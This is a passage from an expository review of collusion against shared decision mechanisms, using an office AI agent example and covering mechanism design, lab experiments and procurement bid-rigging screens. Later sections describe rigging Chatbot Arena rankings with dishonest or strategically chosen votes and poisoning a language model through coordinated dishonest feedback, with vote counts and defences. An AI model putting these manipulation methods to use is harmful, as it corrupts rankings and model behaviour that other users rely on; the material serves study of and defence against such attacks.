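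Martimort and Laffont (1997), in *Collusion Under Asymmetric Information*, made this friction part of the design problem. In terms of an AI agent, events in their framework run as follows:

1. Each principal learns his or her type.
2. The AI agent announces a mechanism, and each principal decides whether to take part.
3. A go-between who doesn't know anyone's type proposes a side contract. For every combination of types, it specifies what the members will report and what they will pay each other. These payments add up to zero.
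4. Each member accepts or refuses. If anyone refuses, there is no coalition and everybody reports independently.
5. If everyone accepts, the members tell the go-between their types and then report as the side contract requires.

The go-between keeps the mathematics manageable, because if Ben proposed the deal himself, Carla could learn something about what he wants from the proposal. The framework also assumes that members keep their side contract, although no court would enforce it. Laffont calls this a shortcut, and thinks that only an analysis of reputation over time can fully justify it.

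A designer who expects a side contract can plan for it. By the collusion-proofness principle, any outcome the designer can reach with a mechanism that people collude to manipulate can also be reached with one that gives them no reason to collude. For example, suppose the AI agent knows that whenever one of Ben and Carla prefers the office strongly and the other weakly, both will report a strong preference. It can then count one strong and one weak report from them as two strong ones. Ben and Carla no longer need to lie, but the decisions are the same and Anna is no better off. The principle makes it easier to search for the best mechanism, but it doesn't make collusion harmless. The AI agent also has to know what the coalition is trying to achieve.

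In Martimort and Laffont's model of two people with two possible types each, collusion does not hurt the designer if the types are independent. *Mechanism Design with Collusion and Correlation* (Laffont and Martimort, 2000) finds that, for a public good, this result changes when types are correlated. Without collusion, even a tiny correlation lets the designer use Crémer and McLean's bets to get honest reports for free. When collusion is possible, a tiny correlation is only slightly better for the designer than none.

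If the correlation is almost perfect, the designer can again come close to the ideal outcome. Laffont adds that this holds only if the colluders remain unsure of each other's types. When colluders know each other's types, even the best mechanism is heavily distorted and makes the same decision for people who want different things. Ben and Carla's Sunday conversations may put them closer to the second case, especially if they know each other too well to lie.

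### Selling the decision to the coalition

Che and Kim (2006) showed in *Robustly Collusion-Proof Implementation* that a designer can often do as well as if collusion were impossible. In their example, a buyer hires one of two suppliers for a job, and each supplier's cost is equally likely to be anything between 0 and 1. In a second-price auction, the lower bidder gets the job and is paid the other's bid, so the buyer pays 2/3 on average. If the suppliers collude, the loser bids 1 and the buyer pays 1.

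The buyer can instead pay a fixed 2/3 to the higher bidder, who then pays the lower bidder to do the job at the lower bid. If the suppliers' costs are 0.3 and 0.9, they bid 0.6 and 0.8. The more expensive supplier receives 0.67, passes on 0.60 and keeps 0.07, while the cheaper one earns 0.30. Whatever they bid, the buyer pays 2/3, so their combined profit is 2/3 minus the cost of the job. Colluding can't increase that profit because the job already goes to the cheaper supplier. Che and Kim call this "selling the firm" to the coalition.

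Collusion is harder to prevent if the designer doesn't want the outcome with the highest total value. For example, a seller may set a minimum price that sometimes leaves an item unsold. The colluders would then like to switch to the highest-value outcome, but Che and Kim proved that, in a single decision, they can't afford to. Let S be the total value of an outcome and R(S) the information rents needed to reach it. Without collusion, the designer picks the outcome with the largest S − R(S). If the coalition has to pay the designer that amount whatever happens, any outcome with a smaller S − R(S) leaves the coalition with less than the rents that outcome requires. Ben and Carla had the same shortage when they needed 2 and had 1.75.

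This seems to conflict with Liu's result that patient people can undo a rule that isn't in their joint interest. The models differ in several ways. For example, payments in Liu's model must add up to zero. Still, private information probably protects a designer much less over many rounds than in a single round.

Che and Kim's result requires everyone to be risk-neutral and able to pay. If types are correlated, it usually also requires at least three people, and if there are exactly three, one of them must have more than two possible types. With two people and two types each, the designer has eight payments to set but twelve conditions to meet. Adding a third person with three types raises the payments to 36 but the conditions only to 29. Anna, Ben and Carla have four types each, so they would normally qualify if all three colluded. Che and Kim leave open the case of partial coalitions with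 correlated types.

If types are independent, Che and Kim can deal with a partial coalition as long as the designer can identify two of its members. Those two then bear the risk of what the designer pays everyone else. This requires extra conditions, which many common problems meet. Anna's protection is fairly weak: honesty remains her best strategy and she never does worse than if she hadn't taken part, but she can still lose much of what she would have had with honest colleagues. Csóka's mechanism guarantees her more. Che and Kim mainly protect the designer's payoff, which in the office example would be the employer's.

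The model's main weakness is its assumption that people agree to take part before they collude. Suppose the two suppliers' costs are 0.8 and 0.9. A fixed payment of 2/3 doesn't cover either cost, so both suppliers would lose money. Each would still sign up if they knew only their own cost, because the other's cost might be low. But if they compare costs first, both refuse and the buyer has no supplier. Both costs exceed 2/3 one time in nine. Colleagues usually know each other before they start using a shared assistant, and they can often stop using it.

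*Optimal collusion-proof auctions* (Che and Kim, 2009) studies auctions in which bidders can collude on whether to take part as well as on their bids. The seller can still do as well as without collusion if, for example, at least one bidder stays outside the coalition.

### Deals backed by threats

In Martimort and Laffont's framework, if a member refuses the side contract, the worst that happens is that everyone reports independently. Economists call this weak collusion. In *Regulatory Mechanism Design with Extortionary Collusion* (Mookherjee and Tsumagari, 2022), the coalition can also threaten a member who refuses, because the side contract sets what the other member will report in that case.

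Their model fits a customer who wants a kitchen remodelled. The contractor knows what the job costs, and the customer can hire an adviser who has a rough idea. Under weak collusion, it makes no difference to the customer whether the contractor or the adviser has more bargaining power, but it matters a great deal if they can threaten each other. The contractor knows everything the adviser knows, so if he has more power, he can take all her gains and have her approve whatever he wants to report, which makes hiring her pointless. If she has more power, hiring her can be worthwhile.

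Mookherjee and Tsumagari use this to explain two reforms. In a 2009–10 experiment in India, Duflo and colleagues randomly assigned pollution auditors to some firms, which had previously chosen their own. The auditors reported more pollution, and actual pollution fell. Italy began assigning auditors to municipal budgets at random in 2011, and property tax revenue and budget surpluses rose. Both results fit the model, but they don't show that anyone made threats. Auditors may have been lenient simply because they wanted their clients to rehire them.

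Ben could also threaten Carla. In the majority vote, she normally gets her way 75% of the time. If Ben knows what she wants and always votes against her, their votes cancel out and Anna decides, so Carla gets her way only 50% of the time. But Ben would then get his way only 50% of the time too, so the threat works only if Carla believes he would carry it out even though it hurts him. Mookherjee and Tsumagari assume that people can commit to such threats, for instance because they deal with each other often and want to keep a reputation for following through.

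The threat is empty if Ben doesn't know what Carla wants. She still gets her way 75% of the time by voting honestly, however he votes. Mechanisms with a guaranteed payoff extend this protection to other kinds of decisions, because Carla can turn down any deal and still expect the guaranteed payoff. They can't protect her from threats outside the mechanism, for example if Ben is also her manager.

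### Favours instead of money

Money makes it easier to hold a coalition together. McAfee and McMillan (1992), in *Bidding rings*, compared groups of colluding bidders with and without side payments. A ring whose members can pay each other in effect holds its own auction among them, but without side payments a ring can do no better than have every member submit the same bid and let chance decide who wins.

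Suppose three bidders each value an item at a random amount between 0 and 100, and the seller sets no minimum price. If they compete in a second-price auction, the winner values the item at 75 on average and pays 50, so the three gain 25 in total. If they all bid zero, a randomly chosen bidder gets the item for free and values it at 50 on average. If they first hold their own auction, and the winner pays the other two, the bidder who values the item most gets it and the three gain 75 in total. Agreeing not to compete therefore adds 25 to the ring's average gain, and side payments add another 25.

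Identical bids have other drawbacks. Hendricks, McAfee and Williams (2014) point out in *Auctions and Bid Rigging* that any member can win for certain by bidding slightly more. Identical bids are also easy to notice, and they became much less common after the US Federal Trade Commission prosecuted many cases in the mid-twentieth century.

Rings that meet repeatedly can trade favours instead of paying each other. In the simplest arrangement, members take turns winning. This wastes as much value as picking a winner at random, because turns don't depend on how much each member wants the item. Hendricks and colleagues describe more refined schemes, in which members tell each other what they want to win and keep a tally so that wins roughly balance over time. They credit Athey and Bagwell (2001) with showing that promises about future wins can replace side payments. Aoyagi (2003) and Skrzypacz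 and Hopenhayn (2004) also studied collusion in repeated auctions.

Mutual favours can be easier to arrange than bribes. Laffont describes a model in which two people can each report on the other. If both have something to hide, they can agree to keep quiet in a single phone call. If only one does, he has to pay the other and risks getting caught. The designer may therefore do better to ask only one of them about the other, so that they can't exchange favours.

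### When loyalty pays

A member stays loyal if the value of future cooperation is greater than the gain from cheating now. Let g be the gain from cheating once, v the average gain per round from keeping the pact, and δ the value of a point in the next round relative to a point in this one. If cheating ends the pact for good, loyalty pays when

g ≤ vδ/(1 − δ), or equivalently δ ≥ g/(g + v).

Ben gains 0.5 points by breaking his promise when Carla cares strongly and he doesn't. The pact is worth 0.0625 points a week to him, so he keeps his promise if δ is at least 0.5/0.5625, or 8/9.

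The factor δ reflects Ben's patience and the chance that the pact will still exist at the next decision. Few people value a benefit next week 11% less than the same benefit this week, so the pact is likely to hold between colleagues who expect to stay. It fails if there is more than a one-in-nine chance that one of them will leave before the next decision, which is quite possible if the AI agent decides only once a year. It also fails if both know which decision will be the last. Neither has a reason to give way in that decision, so neither has a reason to give way in the one before it, and so on back to the first.

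A single important decision can also break the pact. If getting his way one week is worth 10 points to Ben instead of 1, he gains 5 points on average by cheating, and the pact holds only if δ is at least 0.988. The pair can prevent this by agreeing in advance to release each other from the pact in such weeks.

This makes it hard for an AI agent to rely on repetition. Quotas work only if people care about later rounds, but caring about later rounds also makes colluders more loyal to each other. If decisions are frequent and people stay for years, the agent gets a long record, but Ben and Carla also have a reason to keep their promises.

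The calculation so far assumes that Ben and Carla can each tell how strongly the other cares. If they can't, they face the same exaggeration problem as the AI agent and can solve it in a similar way. Suppose they share one token, and only its holder can ask for a favour. When they disagree, both vote for the holder's option if the holder claims to care strongly and the other admits to caring weakly. The holder then gives the token to the other person.

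If both are patient, holding the token is worth about 0.75 points more than not holding it. The holder gains 1 point by using it in a week when his or her preference is strong and 0.5 when it is weak, so it makes sense to save it for a strong week. The other person loses 0.5 points by giving way when his or her own preference is weak and 1 point when it is strong. Getting the token makes up for the smaller loss but not the larger one, so the other person has no reason to lie either. This arrangement also needs δ to be at least 8/9. Because Ben and Carla can't take each other's word, they exchange a favour in one week out of eight instead of one in four. The arrangement therefore brings them only half as much as the original pact.

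### What publishing the reports does

Carla can punish Ben only if she finds out that he cheated. The AI agent might publish all reports so that everyone can check that it follows the rule, but this also lets Carla see immediately if Ben cheated.

Suppose the agent publishes only the decision. If Ben breaks his promise and votes for video, the office still wins when Anna votes for it, and Carla notices nothing. When Anna votes for video, the office loses, and Carla knows that Ben cheated because their two votes would have been enough. She catches him half the time, so loyalty requires δ to be at least 16/17, compared with 8/9 when the reports are public. This means the pact fails if the chance that it ends before the next vote is above about 6%, rather than about 11%.

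Secrecy is a modest obstacle to collusion between two colleagues who meet every week, and a larger one in bigger groups. If nine residents vote, Ben and Carla's option can lose even when both keep their promises, so Carla can't tell from a loss whether Ben cheated. She has to tolerate some cheating or risk ending the pact over a vote they lost even though Ben kept his promise. Secret reports also weaken threats, because Ben can't check whether Carla did as he demanded.

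Secrecy works only if people can't prove how they reported. If Ben's app keeps a copy of his report, he can show it to Carla. The AI agent could let people change their reports until the last moment, so that a screenshot proves little. But this doesn't help if Ben and Carla sit together while they report.

Hiding reports makes the AI agent less accountable. Anna can't verify that it counted her vote correctly or see that Ben and Carla vote together suspiciously often. The agent can still run a joint-frequency test, but nobody else can check the test or challenge its result. One compromise is to give the full record to an auditor whom the principals trust and who takes no part in the decisions. If the auditor keeps the record secret, they can check the agent without revealing the reports to the coalition.

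### What a group can block

The AI agent can also use its future decisions against a coalition. In *Coalitions in Repeated Games*, Ali and Liu (2026) studied when promises and punishments can stop a group from abandoning an arrangement together. In their opening example, three students, X, Y and Z, decide every month which two of them will share a room. The table shows how much each student values each possibility.

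| | Favourite roommate (3) | Other roommate (2) | No roommate (1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | Y | Z | Alone |
| Y | Z | X | Alone |
| Z | X | Y | Alone |

If they decide only once, no arrangement is stable. When X and Y share, Y and Z would both rather share with each other. When they decide every month, they can prevent this with an understanding that if Y leaves X for Z, then X and Z will share from the next month on. Y would get 3 for one month and 1 afterwards, instead of 2 throughout. Staying is better if

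(1 − δ) × 3 + δ × 1 ≤ 2,

which holds when δ is at least 1/2. The punishment is credible because X and Z have similar reasons to stick to the new arrangement.

Z would gain from breaking up the arrangement, but can't do it without Y, who would lose in the end. Ali and Liu show more generally that if a coalition's members are patient and their interests differ at all, people outside it can usually split it by designing a punishment for one particular member. A coalition can withstand punishment only if its members' interests are closely aligned. Punishing all the members in the same way gives them the same interests, so it tends to be less effective than singling one out.

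An AI agent that catches Ben and Carla colluding might then do better to reduce only Ben's influence in later weeks than to reduce both equally. Ben would refuse to collude, and Carla can't collude alone. But the agent would be punishing only one of two equally guilty people, which Ben could reasonably call unfair.

Carla can undo the punishment by secretly compensating Ben. Ali and Liu found that side payments don't protect a coalition if everyone can see them, because the others can base the punishment on who paid whom. Secret side payments can align the members' interests completely, which makes the coalition hard to punish. Favours in later votes are easier for the AI agent to see than cash because it records the votes, but it has no record of favours done outside the office.

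Transparency can also make collusion possible. Ali and Liu applied their model to a labour market in which firms and workers interact repeatedly. If everyone can see past wages, workers can sometimes collude to keep wages high, or firms to keep them low. If only the employer and the employee know the wage, long-term promises and punishments stop working, and the only stable outcomes are those that no group would want to leave if there were just one round.

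In all these examples, everyone can see when a group breaks away from the arrangement. But joint misreporting can look just like honest agreement, so an AI agent would have to decide how much evidence it needs before it punishes anyone.

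## Experiments with people and with AI models that learn from votes

Theories of collusion assume that people work out what benefits them and then do it. Economists have tested parts of this assumption in laboratories, where they assign each participant's preferences and so can tell who is lying. More recently, computer scientists have added simulated votes to the voting records behind public rankings of AI models and measured how far the rankings move.

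### How people use linked votes

*Mechanisms for Efficient Voting with Private Information about Preferences* (Engelmann and Grimm, 2012) reports an experiment with a simple voting game in which only the players know how much they care about the outcome. When the experimenters matched players at random, a claim in one round had no consequences in later rounds. Exaggerating was then the best choice whatever anyone else did, and the players overwhelmingly exaggerated, which led to inefficient decisions.

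They also imposed Jackson and Sonnenschein's quotas on the game, which captured nearly all of the possible efficiency gains. Repeated play without quotas helped little unless players could choose their partners. Players with that choice can punish an exaggerator by leaving, but colleagues usually can't choose whom they share an assistant with.

Storable votes are a looser form of linking. *An experimental study of storable votes* (Casella, Gelman and Palfrey, 2006) tested a version in which a committee meets regularly to make yes-or-no decisions. Each member has a fixed number of votes for the whole series and can divide them among the decisions as they like, but casting more votes on one decision leaves fewer for later ones. Unlike a quota, this limit doesn't require anyone to know how often each member can be expected to care strongly.

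The best strategy is hard to calculate, because the right number of votes to spend now depends on what may come up later and how many votes everyone else has left. Casella and colleagues found that players didn't follow the equilibrium strategies, but did spend more votes on decisions they cared more about. This was enough to get most of the benefit, and efficiency came very close to the theoretical prediction.

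Hortala-Vallve and Llorente-Saguer (2009), in *A Simple Mechanism for Resolving Conflict*, studied two parties who disagree on several issues and settle them all at once. Each party divides a fixed number of votes among the issues. Suppose Anna and Ben disagree on three issues and have six votes each. Anna's priorities are 4, 1 and 1, and Ben's are 1, 1 and 4. If both divide their votes honestly, Anna wins the first issue, Ben wins the third, and they tie on the second. If Anna moves one vote from the first issue to the second, she wins both.

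Hortala-Vallve and Llorente-Saguer report that honest play became less common and equilibrium play more common as players learned, while the players' total benefit almost reached the level the theory predicts. Linked votes can therefore lead to good decisions even when people don't report honestly. But dishonest reports are a problem if the AI agent also wants to test for collusion, because a joint-frequency test relies on knowing what the reports of people acting independently look like. If everyone gradually becomes more strategic, that pattern changes even without a coalition.

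These experiments show that ordinary people can handle linked decisions, but they provide little evidence about coalitions, because two parties with opposed interests have nobody to collude against. In a committee with storable votes, Ben and Carla could benefit from a pact. When they disagree, each might spend two votes and cancel out the other's. If they agree beforehand to spend none, Anna makes that decision, but they have four more votes between them to use against her later.

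There seems to be no published experiment in which a coalition tries to defeat a quota mechanism. Researchers could build one from the office example, with three players, quotas on their reports and a private chat for two of them. The stakes would have to be fairly high, because two players who take turns reporting "strong" each gain only 0.0625 points per round, while the third player loses 0.375. At 50 cents a point, each colluder would earn about 63 cents more over 20 rounds. If few pairs colluded, this might only mean that 63 cents wasn't worth the effort.

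### Talking and paying in auctions

Collusion is much more profitable in auctions, where economists have studied it in more detail. Agranov and Yariv (2017), in *Collusion through Communication in Auctions*, had pairs of people bid for an object. Each person's value for it was equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100 cents, and only that person knew it. Most sessions had ten paying rounds, with new random pairs in each. There were three treatments, which the researchers ran with both second-price auctions and first-price auctions, where the winner pays their own bid:

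- The bidders could not communicate.
- They could chat freely after learning their own values and before bidding.
- They could also send each other money after seeing the result.

Nothing in the experiment forced anyone to keep a promise, so a bidder who had won at a low price could keep the money. In theory, the option to pay afterwards should therefore make no difference.

In practice, chat alone lowered prices by a modest but statistically significant amount. When bidders could also pay each other, the object sold for nothing in over 70% of auctions, and the seller received less than a fifth of the revenue from auctions without communication. Both auction formats were about equally vulnerable to collusion. Winners who had paid close to nothing gave the other bidder 44% of their profit on average, most often exactly half. Payments between bidders were rare when the price was high.

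In a second-price auction, colluding with payments doubles each bidder's expected earnings, from about 17 cents with honest bidding to about 33 cents if the bidder with the higher value gets the object for free and splits the profit equally with the other. Ben and Carla's pact against the quotas raises their payoffs by less than 6%, so people may try less hard to beat an office assistant than the auction results suggest.

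The chats also show that payments made coalition members more honest with each other. Without payments, people seldom told each other their values or planned bids, and those who did often understated them. With payments, they commonly told the truth. A losing bidder has no reason to help the winner get a bargain unless the winner shares the gain, so payments gave the two a common interest. Laffont and Martimort's theory treats private information inside the coalition as an obstacle to collusion, but people in this experiment overcame much of that obstacle by chatting and making promises that could not be enforced.

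Agranov and Yariv also ran repeated auctions, which produced no more collusion than single auctions with chat and payments. In first-price auctions, prices were significantly higher when the auctions were repeated. When bidders in the repeated auctions colluded, they tended to take turns winning, which at a price of zero earns each of them an average of 25 cents per auction instead of 33.

This suggests that people who can only trade favours through a shared assistant will collude less effectively than people who can also pay each other. But the experiment was short, and colleagues who vote together for years have more time to develop a better arrangement than taking turns. The two colluders were also the only bidders, so only the seller lost out. The experiment therefore doesn't show how well two people collude when a third can outbid them or notice what they are doing.

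Bidders can sometimes collude without talking. In *Collusion and equilibrium selection in auctions*, Kwasnica and Sherstyuk studied ascending auctions of several objects, in which bidders could communicate only through their bids. Over repeated auctions, they were often able to keep prices low by signalling through bids, dividing the objects among themselves or taking turns. An AI agent that shows everyone the reports or decisions could give its principals a similar way to coordinate, even if it could stop them from talking to each other.

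### A format that discourages rings

Some auction rules give people less reason to collude. In the Amsterdam auction, the highest losing bidder earns a premium for pushing up the price. This gives even people with little hope of winning a reason to bid rather than stay out and leave the object to someone else.

*Fighting collusion in auctions* (Hu, Offerman and Onderstal, 2011) compared the Amsterdam auction with a first-price auction and an English auction, in which bids rise openly until one bidder remains. All bidders could join a ring in one setting, but only some could in another. Forming a ring cost money, and its members then held their own auction to decide who would represent them and how much the others would receive. The Amsterdam auction led to less collusion than the other two formats. Rings were at least as common in the first-price auction as in the English one.

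The experiment enforced every ring's agreement, so it measured whether people wanted to collude but not whether they would keep their word. Agranov and Yariv's experiment complements it because their bidders could break any promise. Agranov and Yariv also describe an experiment by Noussair and Seres in which a large majority of bidders joined a cartel when they could, and collusion lowered efficiency.

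An AI agent that uses points instead of money could try something similar by giving a few points to whoever came closest to overturning a decision. Anna would then get a few points whenever Ben and Carla outvoted her. But the same rule would reward people for opposing decisions they don't mind, and Ben and Carla could take turns pretending to object to collect the points. The laboratory result supports the general idea of rewarding outsiders for competing, but doesn't show that it would work for preferences.

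### Rigging a public ranking of AI models

Chatbot Arena, also called LMArena, ranks AI models by popular vote. A user enters a question, sees answers from two unnamed models, and votes for the better answer. A high rank is good publicity for the company that made the model, so some people have a reason to vote dishonestly. The ranking combines a long series of reports under a known aggregation rule, although it isn't an AI agent that serves its voters. Researchers can use its published votes to test attacks without changing the real ranking.

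The rule is the Bradley-Terry model, which gives every AI model a score. If two models have scores a and b, the predicted chance that voters prefer the first is

eᵃ / (eᵃ + eᵇ).

The system chooses the scores that best fit all the votes, so a vote between two models can change the rank of a third. For example, a model ranked just below a rival can move ahead if the rival loses a vote to another model.

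*Leaderboard Hacking* (Fleisig, Baumann and colleagues, 2026) traces this weakness to the Borda count, a voting rule that gives a candidate more points the higher each voter ranks it. Earlier research had shown that Bradley-Terry implicitly follows the same rule. Suppose five people rank A, B and C, and a candidate gets 2 points for first place and 1 for second. Three people rank them B, A, C, and two rank them A, B, C. B wins by 8 points to 7. If one of A's supporters moves B to last place, A and B tie at 7. A wins outright, by 7 to 6, only if both supporters do this. Neither has to lie about A, which they still rank first.

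In *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards*, Huang, Nasr and colleagues (2025) simulated attackers who vote only when the model they want to promote appears. Hiding the models' names gave little protection, because simple software could recognise a given model's answers with more than 95% accuracy. Moving a model from fifth place to first took 3,127 votes, and because a given model appears in few contests, the attacker had to enter about 206,000 questions to get that many chances to vote. The lowest-ranked model, which started with far fewer votes, needed only 381 votes to climb four places.

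An attacker can raise a model's rank further, and with fewer questions, by voting in every contest instead of only those in which the model appears. *Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging* (Min, Pang and colleagues, 2025) simulated this using a record of about 1.7 million votes on 129 models. Adding 20,000 dishonest votes, just over 1% of the record, raised a model by about ten places on average, compared with four when the attacker voted only if the model appeared. The model rose five or six places even if it never appeared in the new contests.

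These figures assume that the attacker knows which models are competing. If half of the contests stayed anonymous, the more efficient attacks still gained four to six places. When Min and colleagues added 100,000 simultaneous votes by other people, the attacker lost only about one place on average. In a smaller but more realistic test with 25 models, where the attacker had to identify the models from their answers, the average gain was three to five places.

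Fleisig and colleagues worked with about 100,000 votes on 55 models. Adding at most 10,000 dishonest votes raised a model by up to 20 places, and 23 models could rise by more than ten places. A gain of two or three places took fewer than 2,000 dishonest votes, or 2% of the total. The number needed grows roughly in proportion to the total number of votes, so the same gain in a ranking based on five million votes might take around 100,000.

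### Manipulation without a dishonest vote

People can also manipulate the ranking while voting honestly, by choosing what to ask. Some models perform much better in certain languages than they do overall. Fleisig and colleagues added genuine votes from a single language in which a model did well, and this raised models by up to 15 places. One model rose from 33rd place to 18th when the added contests were all in Hungarian. As few as 500 added votes had some effect.

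Attackers can also raise model A's rank by entering extra copies of another company's model. If A usually beats that model and A's rival doesn't, the copies give A more easy wins. Ten copies raised a model by up to 15 places, although most gains were between one and seven. Extra copies combined with carefully chosen questions raised one model by 45 places.

None of the defences that check reports for honesty would detect such voters. Their votes are sincere, so in a cross-check they would agree with everyone else's on the same questions. A shared assistant could have the same problem if it learns from whatever people choose to comment on. Suppose Ben and Carla both prefer video meetings and agree to comment only on office meetings that went badly. Every comment would be true, but the assistant would learn to rate office meetings as worse than they are.

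One remedy is to group similar questions and give each group the same weight, however many votes it contains. The designer must then decide in advance what counts as similar. Questions in Hungarian are easy to spot, but Fleisig and colleagues gained up to 14 places by selecting questions by subtler traits, such as whether they called for creativity or specialist knowledge.

### How far the defences helped

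Each team tested ways to protect the ranking or estimated what they would cost. The table gives the numerical results, which either come from the teams or follow from simple arithmetic.

| Defence | Who studied it | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Suspend accounts that keep casting the same vote | Min and colleagues | Removed 80% of the gain from one simple attack |
| Flag voters who differ from the usual pattern | Min and colleagues | Caught only 20% after one type of attacker cast about 20% ordinary votes, which reduced the gain by less than 15% |
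| Discard votes that contradict the expected winner | Min and colleagues | Reduced the gain from about ten places to six or seven |
| Accept each question only once | Huang and colleagues | Would raise the cost of reaching first place from about $440 to about $450,000 |
| Give less weight to wins by low-ranked models | Fleisig and colleagues | Reduced the largest gain from added copies from 15 places to eight, but raised the average gain slightly, from 2.74 to 2.81 |

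Making attacks expensive appears to work better than recognising dishonest votes. The $450,000 figure assumes that the attacker must spend $2.20 on each of the 206,000 questions, mostly to train software that recognises the model's answer to that question. This expense doesn't stop a company that can recognise its own model in another way, for instance by hiding a statistical watermark in its answers.

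Discarding unexpected votes also removes honest ones. At the strictest setting that Min and colleagues tested, the system throws out a vote whenever a model with a predicted win rate above 70% loses. If voters honestly prefer one model to another 75% of the time, the system discards the other 25% of their votes, and the favourite wins every vote that remains. A shared assistant that did this would ignore Anna's preference whenever she disagreed with the usual majority.

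Huang and colleagues compared each voter's choices with those of ordinary voters. This exposed attackers who voted at random in contests they didn't care about, but an attacker could avoid detection by copying the published ranking in those contests. The researchers then simulated adding a little noise to the published ranking. More noise made attackers who copied the ranking easier to catch, but it also made the ranking less accurate for everyone else. Publishing an accurate ranking therefore helps both honest users and attackers, as publishing reports does in the office.

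All of these tests compare a suspicious voter with a large crowd of mostly honest ones. An attacker on the leaderboard might contribute 1% of the votes, but Ben and Carla contribute two-thirds of the reports in their office, so they largely determine what looks normal there. Even on the leaderboard, Huang and colleagues consider it almost impossible to stop someone with enough money to hire many real people to cast a few plausible votes each.

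The simulated attackers were computer scripts with a single goal, so they had no conflicting interests to divide them. The experiments measure how much damage a given number of coordinated votes can do, but not whether separate people would coordinate in this way. They represent one person with many accounts better than they represent Ben and Carla. In early 2025, Huang and colleagues reported that Chatbot Arena was not aware of any attempt to manipulate its ranking in this way.

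### Feedback that changes a model's behaviour

Votes can also change what an AI model does. Many companies train models on users' ratings of their answers, and Kleine Buening and colleagues note that the standard methods for this also implicitly use the Borda count. Training methods that make honesty everyone's best strategy avoid this problem, but they may produce a much worse result for the group.

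*LLM Hypnosis* (Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues, 2025) tested how much one dishonest user can achieve with ordinary access. The attacker could choose what to ask and which answers to approve, but couldn't write the answers. The attacker led the model to produce a false statement some of the time and approved it whenever it appeared. This could make the model more likely to repeat the statement to other people. The main experiments used a small model with seven billion parameters, and 200 of the 2,000 training examples came from the attacker.

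Before training, the model chose a false claim about an invented animal in 5% of multiple-choice tests. Afterwards, it chose the claim 51% or 65% of the time, depending on how the attacker phrased the questions. The model's general abilities hardly changed, so a company that checked only those would probably miss the attack.

Adding honest feedback didn't dilute the effect much. In a test with false financial news, the model preferred the false answer 34% of the time before the attack. With 100 dishonest ratings among about 10,000 ordinary ones, it did so 73% of the time. Hillel and colleagues think the dishonest ratings all shift the model in the same direction, while the honest ones concern other subjects and don't counteract that shift. If so, the number of dishonest ratings matters more than their share.

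The effect was much weaker when the model had to answer in its own words. For invented facts and false news, the attack had no visible effect in those tests until the amount of dishonest feedback was very large. In one preliminary test with 5,000 dishonest ratings out of 10,000, the model repeated the false claim in 16% of its answers. Computer code was an exception, with only 200 dishonest ratings leading the model to write an insecure version of a program in 60% of cases. The model could already write both secure and insecure versions, so the feedback only had to make the insecure one more likely.

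The training method also seems to matter. The main experiments used a method that learns from separate approvals and disapprovals. When Hillel and colleagues switched to one that learns from pairs of answers, the model chose the false claim about the invented animal in 11% of multiple-choice tests and repeated it in 5% of open answers. They describe the effects as comparable, but 11% is far below 51%. The pairwise result is evidence that the weakness isn't limited to one method, but it's weaker evidence that the weakness is equally serious in both.

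Damaging the feedback as a whole takes far more coordination. In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) corrupted a growing share of the preference labels used to train reward models, which predict what people will approve of. Between a sixth and a third of the labels had to be wrong before the reward signal fell by half. When half were wrong, choosing answers with the reward model was no better than choosing at random. The usual accuracy measure barely changed as the corruption increased, so it was of little use for detecting the damage.

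The two results are compatible because they concern different kinds of harm. A few hundred ratings on one narrow subject can change what a model prefers on that subject, since hardly anyone else rates it. A coalition would have to outweigh honest feedback on many subjects at once to ruin the model's general sense of what people like. This suggests that a shared assistant is most vulnerable to collusion on rare decisions. If Ben and Carla are the only people who ever comment on the choice of caterer, the assistant has no other reports to compare theirs with.

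The company could ask people to confirm their feedback, but Wu's experiment suggests this would be unreliable. Wu secretly swapped participants' stated preferences between two texts, and they failed to notice 91% of the time. Limits on each account help against one person who submits 200 ratings, but less against 20 people who submit ten each. Hillel and colleagues tested only a single scripted attacker, so it remains unknown how easily 20 people with their own interests would agree on what the model should say.

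## Traces of coordinated reporting in real records

Outside the laboratory, researchers have only the record of what people reported, but collusion can leave traces in it. Economists have developed screens to find these traces, and have tried most of the screens on procurement auctions, in which firms bid for public contracts and the lowest bid usually wins. These auctions produce long public records, and prosecutions sometimes reveal which firms colluded, so researchers can check a screen against known cartels.

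Economists know roughly what a competing firm wants, which is profit, so they can recognise bids that make no sense for a firm acting alone. An AI agent has no such benchmark for judging a report about preferences, such as how often Ben wants to meet at the office.

### Reports that don't fit people's circumstances

A firm with high costs should tend to bid high. Porter and Zona (1993), in *Detection of Bid Rigging in Procurement Auctions*, used this to study 116 highway paving contracts in New York State. Several members of a ring bid on most of the contracts, but only one of them bid seriously, while the others submitted phony higher bids. For firms outside the ring, both the bids and their ranking were related to measures of cost. The ranking of the ring's phony bids was unrelated to cost, because the firms that submitted them weren't trying to win.

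The comparison worked because some firms had stayed out of the ring, so their bids could serve as a baseline for ordinary bidding. In a three-person office with two colluders, only Anna's reports could serve as a baseline.

Bajari and Ye (2003) proposed two tests for collusion and applied them to 441 contracts in Minnesota and the Dakotas for seal coating, a treatment that protects road surfaces. Both tests start by estimating how each firm's bids depend on known facts about that firm. If firms compete, these facts should affect everyone's bids in the same way, so two firms that swapped circumstances would also swap bids. This condition is called exchangeability. Competition should also produce conditional independence, which means that the part of one firm's bid left unexplained by the known facts does not help predict another's. Bajari and Ye also asked two owners of leading firms, who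 had over 50 years of experience between them, what they believed about costs in the industry, and used the answers in their analysis.

A conditional-independence test resembles the joint-frequency test, except that the AI agent first allows for known circumstances. Suppose 200 of 1,000 weeks fall in school holidays, when Ben and Carla each prefer video 90% of the time. In other weeks, each prefers video half the time, and their preferences are otherwise unrelated. They will want the same option in about 564 weeks. An agent that ignores the holidays would predict only 513, and the difference is more than three standard deviations. If it analyses holiday weeks separately, the discrepancy disappears. But any unknown shared circumstance will still look like collusion.

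### What happens in near-ties

When two competing firms bid almost the same amount, which one wins is largely luck. Several recent screens for collusion test for near-ties in which the winner does not seem to depend on luck.

Kawai and Nakabayashi (2022), in *Detecting Large-Scale Collusion in Procurement Auctions*, studied about 42,000 Japanese construction auctions worth some $40 billion. The government set a secret maximum price, and if every bid exceeded it, the firms bid again. The firm with the lowest first bid was also lowest in the second round more than 95% of the time, however small its lead had been. Competing firms with nearly equal first bids should each have about an even chance of being lower the second time. The second- and third-lowest bidders did change places about half the time. This pattern would be expected if the firms had chosen the winner beforehand and the others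 bid only for show.

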